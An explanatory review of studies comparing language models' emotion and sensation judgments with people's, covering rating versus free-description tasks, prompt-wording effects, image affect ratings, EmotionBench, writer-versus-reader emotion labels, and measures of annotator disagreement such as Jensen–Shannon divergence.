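Companies first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. The second stage seems to explain a small part of the gap. With the same prompt, the base version of Qwen3 8B scored 0.453 and the finished version 0.359. The base version also mentioned more internal states, though still fewer than people did. Base models needed extra examples to complete the task, and those examples can influence the answers, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

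Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but their results for 119 concrete words only partly support this. The correlations were higher than for abstract concepts, between 0.36 and 0.53, against a human ceiling of 0.92. Even the best model was much further from people on concrete words than it would be on a typical test of ratings.

### Rating on request

The same 21 models did far better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions than in free description. For emotion, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed with "I relate this word with human emotion." Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87. Its gap to people was about 0.1, compared with about 0.6 for the best model in free description.

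The two tasks used different words and categories, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared the tasks on the 93 words and three categories they shared. On average, the models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling when they rated the words and 31.8% when they described them.

How well a model rated sensations was almost unrelated to how well it described concepts. Gemini 3 Flash came third at rating nouns and 19th at describing the 293 words, while Gemma 3 27B came eighth at rating and last at describing. Across all 21 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about −0.11, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. Larger models in the same family tended to be better at rating sensations, but size didn't reliably help with free description.

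The models' internal activity gives some further evidence that they have information they don't use in free description. Chlapanis and colleagues found signals inside two small Gemma models that correlated with people's ratings of most dimensions, usually at between 0.6 and 0.8. When they strengthened a signal linked to feelings in one model, the share of internal states in its descriptions rose by 9.4 percentage points.

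An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), also found that a model's concepts depend on how you ask about them. It compared lists of features with similarity judgments for the same 30 items. People's answers to the two tasks implied much the same relationships between the items, but the models' answers did not.

All this limits what you can learn from a test that gives the model a scale. Suppose a model rates *justice* 5 out of 7 for its link to emotion, just as people do. The question already mentions emotion, so the model only has to estimate the strength of the link. If you ask the same model to explain what justice means to people, it may not mention anger or relief. A good score on word norms therefore shows that a model can answer questions about feelings and sensations, but not that it will bring them up when they matter.

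This distinction matters for a chatbot that writes stories or talks to people about their problems, because users rarely tell it which feelings to consider. The rating test suits a researcher who only needs estimates of how emotional 10,000 words are. Four-word lists are an imperfect guide to longer writing, and nobody has yet shown that models with more human-like lists also write more human-like prose.

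### How wording changes a model's preferences

Asking a model which of two things it prefers avoids the scale but introduces other problems. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer depends on the exact wording of the question. They started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a model paraphrase it until they had 50 versions. The items were 200 numbers, 200 first names and 199 invented city names. For each kind of item, they made about 200 pairs and showed each pair in both orders with all 50 questions, or about 20,000 comparisons per model.

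Five fairly small models shared some strong preferences. They chose the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time, and the more popular baby name of 2020 65% to 75% of the time. Most also tended to prefer names with softer sounds. The paper's title refers to the invented words *bouba*, which sounds soft and round to most people, and *kiki*, which sounds sharp.

Small changes in wording could weaken or reverse these preferences. When the question was "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the name that came first in the alphabet, or the smaller number. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but it has nothing to do with preference. Other effects are harder to explain. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also gave unusual results, though it seems to mean the same as the original question. When the question was phrased as a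 command, the model tended to choose whichever option it saw first.

The order of the options sometimes mattered more than the options themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two cities only 39% of the time. Wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variation in choices, depending on the model and the kind of item. Gemini 3 Flash was less sensitive, and for numbers and names its answers varied no more between wordings than expected by chance. Larger models may be less sensitive too, but Blumer and colleagues didn't test them. They also didn't ask people the 50 questions, so we can't tell from the study whether models are more easily swayed than people.

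Choosing the question that gives the most consistent answers may not solve the problem. Blumer and colleagues measured consistency by finding the ranking of items that best fitted a model's choices and calculating the share of choices that went against it. When they asked which number Gemini 2.5 Flash would "personally fancy", the share was about a third. It was lowest, at 0.2%, when they asked which number the model would put first, but the model had treated that question as a sorting task.

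A better approach is to use several wordings, show every pair in both orders, and report how much the results vary. Testers should also give people the same set of questions, because a difference between people and a model may otherwise come from the wording. Wording also affects free descriptions. Adding one sentence that asked for what an ordinary person would write raised Claude Opus 4.6's correlation with people from about 0.26 to 0.34. This would have moved the model from 15th place to fourth if the other models' scores had stayed the same.

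## Do models judge images, events and personal stories as people do?

Recent models rate how pleasant an image is much as people do on average, but they are less accurate about how strongly people react to images and events. When someone writes about their own life, models often name a different emotion from the one the writer reports. Human readers often do too, so the text may not contain enough information to identify the writer's emotion.

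### Images

In August 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had several popular models rate words and images that people had already rated for emotion. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.9 or higher in many cases. Agreement was best for happiness and weaker for arousal. The models matched people better on five emotions (happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust) than on valence and arousal, and their ratings varied much less than people's.

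Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, compared seven models' ratings with people's for each emotion separately, using images from collections psychologists use to evoke emotions. They asked each model 50 times per image how strongly it would make an average person feel, for example, disgust, and averaged the answers. The table gives Pearson correlations for two of the collections, IAPS (692 images) and NAPS (504 images).

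| Rating | Average of seven models, IAPS | Gemini 3 Flash, IAPS | Human ceiling, IAPS | Gemini 3 Flash, NAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Sadness | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Fear | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Disgust | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Anger | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Surprise | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Valence | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
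| Arousal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The models did as well on valence as on any named emotion, so the weaker result for valence and arousal in the Johns Hopkins study may come mostly from arousal. People agree less about arousal than about valence, but that explains only part of the gap between the models' results on the two. On IAPS, Gemini 3 Flash reached 90% of the human ceiling for valence and only 68% for arousal. The models tended to overestimate how strongly people react, and their arousal ratings for IAPS differed from the human averages by about two points on a nine-point scale.

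Surprise depends on what someone expected, which a photograph rarely shows. The human ratings can also be odd. People gave a high surprise rating to an image of two nude men, and Nowicki and colleagues suspect this was partly because the survey had no more suitable label, such as sexual arousal. A model that rated the image low for surprise would score worse despite giving a fairly sensible answer.

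In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 17 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models rated 900 images from another collection, OASIS, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 to 0.92 for valence and 0.53 to 0.71 for arousal. The models also exaggerated differences in valence, rating two images about 1.2 points apart when people's average ratings were one point apart.

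The researchers then told the models to answer as a young, middle-aged or older adult. Sixteen of the 17 models gave lower valence ratings on average as an older adult than as a young one. The error was clearest for 54 images that the collection marks as sensitive but that people found pleasant. The models rated these images 0.85 points lower as an older adult than as a young one, whereas real older participants rated them 0.44 points higher than younger participants did. The size of the human difference is uncertain because only 41 of the 822 participants were 60 or older, but its 95% interval (0.10 to 0.86) is entirely above zero.

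A model can therefore predict the average viewer well but be wrong about a particular group. Nowicki and colleagues also gave two models each rater's age, gender and country, which generally made the predictions slightly worse.

### EmotionBench

Events are harder to judge than most images in these collections, which need no backstory. The same event can make one person angry and another relieved. In *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023) made the first large attempt to compare models' and people's emotional responses to events. Their benchmark, EmotionBench, has 428 situations from 18 psychology papers, covering anger, anxiety, depression, frustration, jealousy, guilt, fear and embarrassment. In one situation, you can't keep your promises to your children.

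EmotionBench's main measure is PANAS, a questionnaire psychologists use to record mood. It lists ten positive states, such as *inspired*, and ten negative ones, such as *afraid*. Respondents rate each from 1 to 5, so the positive and negative totals each run from 10 to 50. Models and people filled it in before and after being asked to imagine themselves in one of the situations. EmotionBench compares the change in models' scores with the change in people's, so unlike emotional intelligence tests, it needs no answer key.

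The human data come from 1,266 people, with at least seven responses per situation. They cover at most 180 of the 428 situations, because Huang and colleagues chose no more than five for each of 36 types. The table shows average scores before and after. The after scores were calculated from the reported changes.

| | Positive, before | Positive, after | Negative, before | Negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
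| People | 28.0 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.0 | 33.2 | 22.7 | 29.7 |

Most models' scores moved in the same direction as people's, but often much too far. GPT-4's positive score fell by 27.6 points, compared with 5.1 for people, but ended within a point of theirs because it had started almost at the maximum. GPT-4's negative score shows the exaggeration more clearly, since it ended about eight points above people's. GPT-3.5's negative score, by contrast, barely changed.

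The models' answers depended on the situation and were not always negative. When Huang and colleagues rewrote some situations to be positive or neutral, for example by saying that you keep every promise to your children, GPT-3.5's positive score was 14.3 points higher than for the originals and its negative score was 10.4 points lower.

The models responded wrongly to one situation, in which you buy something and then discover that an acquaintance paid much less for the same item. People felt worse, but Huang and colleagues report that the negative scores of all the models fell, and conclude that models don't feel envy. GPT-4's negative score can't have fallen, because it was already at the minimum of 10. For the other models, a lower score shows only that they predicted the wrong reaction.

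### What the questionnaires assume

A person who fills in PANAS reports a mood they already had, but there is no evidence that a model has such a mood. The second score is still useful, because the prompt describes a situation and the model can estimate how someone in it would answer. The first score is harder to interpret, because the prompt describes no person or situation. GPT-4's first score of 49.8 may just reflect training to sound cheerful. It is therefore safer to compare the scores after each situation than the changes between the first and second scores, although EmotionBench emphasizes the changes.

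Questionnaires also rest on the assumption that people's answers are related to their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with a questionnaire designed for language models. For four of the five traits it measured, a model's answers predicted neither how people perceived its behaviour nor objective measures of that behaviour; verbosity was a partial exception. These were lasting traits, so the result doesn't directly cover moods, but it is a reason not to expect a model with a high anger score to write angrily.

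To look for an effect on behaviour, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to describe 20 demographic groups. It refused none of the requests without a situation, 12.5% after positive situations and 29.5% after negative ones. The researchers treat a refusal as a sign that the model was about to write something toxic. But the unpleasant text in the prompt could also have triggered a safety filter, so the refusals are weak evidence of a change in mood.

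A third assumption is that the score depends on the situation and not on incidental details of the prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes language models whose moral judgments were as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the questions and tried several prompts on the situations meant to cause anger, GPT-3.5's average scores stayed similar, which supports the assumption for one model and one emotion.

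Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 eight more complex questionnaires, one for each emotion, that don't name the emotion directly. The one for anger, for example, asks whether you sometimes can't resist hitting someone. Only the depression score changed reliably after the model read a situation, and Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 could not connect two situations that cause the same emotion. However, no people took these questionnaires. Someone whose classmates contradict them may be annoyed without becoming any more likely to hit people, so people's scores might not change either.

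*Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of AI agents, reran EmotionBench on GPT-3.5 to check that its software reproduced the original scores, which doesn't test how well the model agrees with people. *AttuneBench* (2026) uses PANAS, EmotionBench's main questionnaire, as psychologists intended, to record the moods of people taking part in conversations. It then checks how well 11 models track those people's emotions. The models' overall scores averaged 54.5 for conversations in which the person's mood became more positive and 50.0 for those in which it stayed about the same.

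### Short stories

*Emotionally Aligned?*, by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, used longer descriptions of events and asked about the emotions directly. Its 11 stories, each 100 to 200 words long and meant to cause a particular emotion, came from an earlier study in which 106 people had judged them. Seven stories covered happiness, joy, pride, boredom, fear, sadness and shame. The other four covered anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, which are easier to confuse. The models either rated each emotion from 0 to 1 or picked the best fit, ten times per story.

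The researchers used linear regression, which fits a straight line relating the models' ratings to people's. If x is a human rating, x̂ the value the line predicts for it and x̄ the average human rating, then

R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

An R² of 1 means the line predicts people's ratings perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. With a single straight line, R² is the square of the Pearson correlation, so an R² of 0.68 corresponds to a correlation of 0.82. The second task replaces the ratings with the share of people, or of a model's runs, that chose each emotion.

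| R² | Seven basic emotions, rated | Seven basic emotions, best one chosen | Four negative emotions, rated | Four negative emotions, best one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.5 | not tested | not tested | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.00 |

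All four models tested on the basic emotions rated them fairly well, but most did much worse on similar negative emotions. GPT-4o had the best R² on the similar negative emotions, even though it overestimated their intensity in every story. R², like the Pearson correlation, ignores a constant offset.

The low R² values make the match look worse than it is. The typical error in these ratings was small, at 0.02 to 0.03 points, compared with 0.08 or 0.09 for the basic emotions. R² can be low despite small errors if the ratings hardly differ from one another. Also, with four stories and four emotions, there are at most 16 averages to compare, so a few of them can change R² a lot.

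Hota and colleagues argue that models need an explicit theory of how people appraise events. Such a theory could help them distinguish despair, which tends to follow a loss that nobody can undo, from rage. The researchers didn't test a model with such a theory added.

### What readers think and what writers report

All these studies compare models with how an average person would react. For a personal story, models could also be compared with how the writer felt. If a writer posts a cheerful holiday photo on a day when they felt lonely, readers would probably think they felt joy, but the writer would report loneliness. A model that answers "joy" would agree with the readers but be wrong about how the writer felt.

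Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions they had expressed in each post, or chose "neutral". Six other people and five models then labelled every post. The researchers scored these labels with F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the reader's labels that the writer had also chosen, and recall (R) is the share of the writer's labels that the reader found:

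F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They calculated all three for each emotion and averaged the results.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the writer's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than people mainly because they identified more of the writer's emotions. Readers similar to the writer did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. Neither the models nor the readers did well overall. If a benchmark used readers' labels as its answer key, many writers' labels for their own posts would count as wrong. The writers' labels are also imperfect, because some were for posts written months earlier, and they recorded what the post expressed, which can differ from what the writer felt.

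The gap also exists in speech. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, used recordings of people who talked for about two minutes and then rated their own mood. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which is like the Pearson correlation but also penalizes offsets. Listeners' ratings did not agree with the speakers' own for arousal, and agreed only moderately for valence (about 0.3). A model trained on listeners' ratings of other recordings scored 0.48 when predicting listeners' ratings of these speakers' arousal, but 0.03 when predicting the speakers' own ratings.

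Agreement was much higher in a set of acted conversations, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. Those speakers had rated themselves while watching the recordings afterwards, which probably made them judge more like an outside observer. Valence was also easier to predict when the subject mattered to the speaker. On the two-minute talks, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.8 for those with the highest personal significance, and several models scored near zero for those with the lowest. However, gpt-oss-20B had also assigned the significance ratings, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them for obvious errors.

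### Guessing the word a writer used

*Fluent but Unfeeling*, by Shu, Joshi and colleagues, used writers' own words as the standard on a much larger scale. Its 2026 benchmark, EXPRESS, contains 33,679 personal accounts from Reddit, averaging 259 words each. Software looked for phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word, and hid that word. The collection uses 251 different emotion words. In one post, where the hidden word is *afraid*, someone has won a film role but worries that the director will find out about their lack of acting experience.

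Shu and colleagues scored the guesses of 14 models in three ways. The strictest measure counts only exact matches. The other two use a word list that links each emotion word to any of eight basic emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive or negative sentiment. The second measure counts a guess as correct only if it matches the correct word on all ten categories, as *furious* matches *angry*. The third uses F1 to give partial credit when only some of the links match.

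For example, suppose the list links *afraid* to fear and negative sentiment, and *anxious* to those two plus anticipation. A model that guesses *anxious* instead of *afraid* fails the first two measures. On the third, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8.

| Model and prompt | Exact word | All ten links | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 38.8% | 0.711 |
| GPT-4o with four similar posts as examples | 36.4% | 43.6% | 0.738 |
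| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 31.0% | 38.3% | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 33.8% | 0.675 |
| RoBERTa | 31.8% | 36.9% | 0.658 |
| Random links | not applicable | 0.1% | 0.322 |

RoBERTa, a small 2019 model with 125 million parameters, guessed the exact word as often as GPT-4o did. It was trained to fill in hidden words, so EXPRESS partly measures skill at guessing missing words, which is different from judging how somebody feels. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed the same when it was given 1,000 posts in full, with about 1,000 extra words each.

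Writers most often used simple words, such as *happy*, *scared*, *sad*, *tired* and *embarrassed*. The best models overused *anxious*, *frustrated*, *overwhelmed*, *grateful*, *ashamed* and *relieved*. They tended to replace more specific words with *anxious* or *frustrated*, and so missed people who were disheartened, irritated, restless or panicked. They also often chose a milder word, such as *angry* instead of *furious* or *afraid* instead of *terrified*, whereas with images, models overestimated intensity.

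Many of the wrong guesses were reasonable. Three emotion experts compared the writer's word with GPT-4o's for 213 posts where the two differed, without knowing which was which. A majority of the experts preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts, preferred the writer's for 89, and judged the two equally good for five. There was no majority for the other 22. All three agreed on only 36% of the posts.

The experts' preferences show that the hidden word is often one of several that would fit, not that GPT-4o knew how the writers felt better than they did. EXPRESS also has no scores for human readers. Readers did badly enough in Li and colleagues' study that a model that guesses a third of the words correctly may be doing about as well as a person would.

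### Can people recognize the emotion a model tries to express?

In the opposite test, a model writes a sentence to express a given emotion, and people judge whether it does. This is important for people who communicate through a device because they can't easily speak or type. They could enter a few keywords and an emotion, and a model would write the full sentence.

Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, compared four ways to specify the emotion. For *anxious*, they were:

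- the plain word "anxious"
- levels in words: low valence, high arousal and low dominance
- the same three levels as numbers from −5 to 5: −1, 2.5 and −2.5
- an emoji

GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote sentences for 18 emotions, with each emotion given in four forms, including a plain word and an emoji. Participants then saw an emotion in one of these forms and chose the best of four sentences, one written from each form. For *anxious* and the keywords *finals*, *semester* and *math*, the plain word produced a sentence about feeling nervous before the exams, while the emoji produced "I'm so happy I passed my math finals this semester!"

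Participants who saw the plain word chose the sentence written from it 61.9% of the time for GPT-4 and 57.5% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing. Those who saw levels in words chose the matching sentence 52.0% of the time for GPT-4 and 31.2% for Llama. Those who saw numbers did poorly, and those who saw emojis did barely better than guessing for GPT-4, at 29.7%.

Numbers may have produced poor results because the models handled them badly or because the participants who saw them misread them after only a short lesson on what the scales meant. The result for plain words is easier to interpret. Everyone in that group judged all four sentences against the same familiar word, so the models must have expressed the emotion better when given the word than when given numbers or an emoji.

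Plain words weren't best for every emotion. In a second test, participants rated how well each sentence conveyed its emotion, and Llama did worse when *surprised* and *excited* were given as words than when they were given on either kind of scale. The groups were small, with 25 to 29 online workers each, and Choudhury and colleagues did not test the sentences with people who rely on communication devices. For now, designers of these devices have good reason to offer buttons labelled "angry" or "grateful" instead of numeric sliders, but they should check with users that the sentences sound like something they would say.

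## What should a model match when people disagree?

When people disagree about the emotion in a text, the most informative target for a model is the distribution of their answers. Language models still match this distribution poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group doesn't reliably improve the match and can worsen it. Training on human answers helps more, but mainly for predicting the people whose answers were in the training data.

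Suppose half the readers of a comment find it funny and half find it hostile. If one half answers 5 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 1, the average is 3, which no reader chose. A majority vote is no better, because one more reader could swing it either way. Someone deciding whether to post the comment would want to know about both reactions.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a real Reddit comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so a test based on averages would treat them as identical, though the women's ratings varied more. Eight people are too few to show how men and women differ in general.

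### Error or information?

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, describes two ways of handling disagreement. Some researchers try to remove it by taking a majority vote or dropping the texts that people disagree about. Others keep every answer because several may be reasonable. Plank reserves the word "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention.

Real collections of ratings contain both genuine disagreement and careless or dishonest answers. To build *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) paid online workers to rate the valence, arousal and dominance of 10,062 English sentences from 1 to 5. They deleted about 10% of the ratings because the workers had given the lowest value on all three scales, a combination so unlikely that it suggested cheating.

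Carelessness is less likely to explain most of the disagreement in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a set of 58,009 Reddit comments. Three people labeled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral", and two more labeled it if the first three had no label in common. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found that everyone chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments.

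The same split can also have different causes. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) compares labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with those in GoEmotions and another collection. Some people apply emotion labels broadly and others sparingly, and people draw the line between similar emotions in different places. Two readers may therefore understand a passage the same way and still label it differently.

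Human labels are not always better than a model's, and a model that matched the original raters perfectly would also match their mistakes. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), people who compared GPT-4's labels with the original human labels preferred GPT-4's 62% of the time, and 66.4% of the time for GoEmotions.

### Entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence

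Let p(k) be the share of people who choose emotion k. Entropy measures how divided they are:

H(p) = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k)

It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly between two emotions. Its maximum rises with the number of emotions people choose.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the model's answers are from people's. Let q(k) be the share of the model's answers that name emotion k, and let m(k) be the average of p(k) and q(k). Then

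D(p‖m) = Σ p(k) × log₂ [p(k) / m(k)]

JSD = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no emotion in common. Here is an invented example in which a model always gives people's most common answer:

| | People (p) | Model (q) | Average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| amusement | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| annoyance | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| neutral | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

For people, D is 0.6 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.2 × log₂ 2 + 0.2 × log₂ 2, or 0.151. For the model, it is log₂ 1.25, or 0.322. The divergence is half their sum, about 0.24. This model would get full marks on a test based on the majority label, although 40% of people chose another label. The entropy is 1.37 for people and 0 for the model. If the model always answered "annoyance", the divergence would be 0.61.

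Some studies, such as *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), instead report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. That would be 0.49 in the first example, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable. The measure also ignores how similar two emotions are, so a model that answers "anger" when people said "annoyance" scores as badly as one that answers "joy".

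### What 640,000 answers showed

Inoshita and colleagues took 2,000 texts each from GoEmotions and EmoBank. Four models labelled or rated every text ten times at each of four temperatures, which makes 640,000 answers. For comparison, the researchers included RoBERTa, a much smaller model that had been trained on GoEmotions labels. These are the results for GoEmotions:

| Model | Average divergence from people | Correlation between the model's entropy and people's |
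|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

The four language models' distributions were far from people's. Their correlations of about 0.2 also mean that a model's uncertainty between labels is a poor guide to whether people disagree. All four models are small or inexpensive, so the leading models of 2026 may do better.

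Part of the gap comes from having so few raters. Suppose a model exactly matched the population's 60/20/20 split in the example above. Its divergence from the answers of three people drawn at random from that population would still average about 0.17, because three people can't split 60/20/20. Entropy is affected even more, because if three people choose one label each, it can only be 0, 0.92 or 1.58.

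*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) measured a similar effect in a reading task with three possible answers. Training on three raters per item gave 81% of the possible improvement in a divergence measure, but only 51% in the correlation between entropies. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) suggests about 20 raters per item for measuring how polarized people are. But RoBERTa still reached 0.471 with the same noisy labels, so noise doesn't explain all of the language models' poor results.

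However, RoBERTa may have had an unfair advantage, because Inoshita and colleagues seem to have drawn their texts from the whole of GoEmotions, which includes the comments RoBERTa was trained on.

People and models also received different instructions. Demszky and colleagues told people to choose only emotions they were reasonably confident about, while the models had to select all that applied. Adding up the differences for all 28 labels suggests that GPT-5.4-mini chose about 0.6 more labels per comment than people did, Claude 0.8 more and Llama 1.0 more. Qwen chose only 0.1 more, and it had the lowest divergence. A stricter instruction might therefore have narrowed the gap between models and people.

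Qwen overused "neutral", which avoids large errors, so its good score doesn't show that it understood the comments best. On EmoBank, it had the lowest mean absolute error (0.412 points, against 0.512 for GPT-5.4-mini) because it kept its ratings close to the middle of the scale. But its valence ratings correlated less with people's than GPT-5.4-mini's did (0.486 against 0.669).

### Gratitude and realization

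The models matched people best on emotions that writers tend to name. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues correlated the share of people who chose it for each comment with the share of times the model chose it. The correlations were 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.51 to 0.66 for love, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization. A grateful comment usually contains the word "thanks", but readers need context to notice that someone has just realized something.

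To test this explanation, the researchers scored how openly the comments express each emotion. The score combines how close the emotion's name is in meaning to the comments with that label and how many of those comments contain a word linked to the emotion in a published list. The score's correlation with the models' results across the 28 labels was 0.51. The word list alone had a correlation of 0.28, which could be due to chance.

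Human disagreement probably accounts for some of the pattern too. Demszky and colleagues found that people agreed most about gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least about grief and nervousness. The models also did badly on nervousness, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.13, but no model could closely match labels that people rarely agree on.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Inoshita and colleagues tried three ways to bring a model's distribution closer to people's without retraining it:

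- Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens the whole distribution.
- Bias correction subtracts the model's average excess for each emotion. If a model chooses disapproval too often, it lowers disapproval everywhere.
- Isotonic regression fits a curve for each emotion that converts the model's share into a human share without ever reversing their order.

They fitted each correction on four-fifths of the comments and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average divergence.

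| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression helped most, cutting Llama's divergence by 14%, but it made Qwen's slightly worse. No corrected model came close to RoBERTa's 0.299. The corrections also have to be fitted to human labels, and anyone with enough labels could train a small model instead.

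### Ten answers from one model are not ten people

The biggest weakness of this method is that repeated answers from one model vary around a single judgment, so they can't stand in for answers from different people. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Qwen's divergence from 0.547 to 0.454, although the model had learned nothing more about people. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the samples only to estimate how the model spreads its probability over the labels.

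Training also narrows that spread. According to *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), this happens because training rewards the single best-rated answer and because most training tasks have only one correct answer. A higher temperature can't restore the variety that training has removed, according to research cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

A model might predict that 40% of readers would find a comment hostile and still answer "funny" every time it is asked for a label, so it makes sense to ask for the percentage directly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared asking for the share of people who would say yes with asking for an answer ten times. It tested both methods in 120 setups, using GoEmotions, hate speech and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking for the share predicted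 where people disagreed better in 95% of the setups, but repeated answers were usually better for predicting the majority label.

The predictions were still weak. Ni and colleagues asked whether a comment expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and correlated the predicted disagreement with the actual disagreement. The best language model reached correlations of 0.27 for positive, 0.44 for negative and 0.18 for ambiguous emotion, while DeBERTa, a small model trained on human labels, reached 0.34, 0.53 and 0.29. This supports the finding that training on the task matters more than model size.

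Ni and colleagues also picked out comments where a third to a half of the raters disagreed with the majority. A program that always answered "50%" would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points on these comments. The language models were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the question and the prompt.

Reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers, beat ordinary chat models in only 18% of the comparisons on texts that people labelled differently. In a small sample that the researchers read, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way. Asking an ordinary chat model to think step by step did help.

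### Answering as a member of a group

If people's backgrounds explain some of their disagreement, a model could answer once as each kind of person. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 open-weight models and 43,402 human ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They scored the similarity of two distributions of ratings by how far the ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one into the other. Turning the four men's ratings of the Reddit comment into the four women's takes an average move of one point. The largest possible move is four points, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, even though the two groups' averages are equal.

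When not told to answer as a member of a group, the models gave answers closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought nearly all the base models closer to that group's raters. For models trained to follow instructions, the average effect was close to zero, but similarity rose for White raters and men and fell for Black and Asian raters and women. The largest drops in similarity were on offensiveness. When these models answered as a Black person, their similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074, as if each rating had moved another 0.3 points away.

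The models seem to have exaggerated some real differences between groups and added others that were almost absent from the human ratings. On the five-point scale, Black raters found the comments 0.21 points more offensive than average, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.32. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.16.

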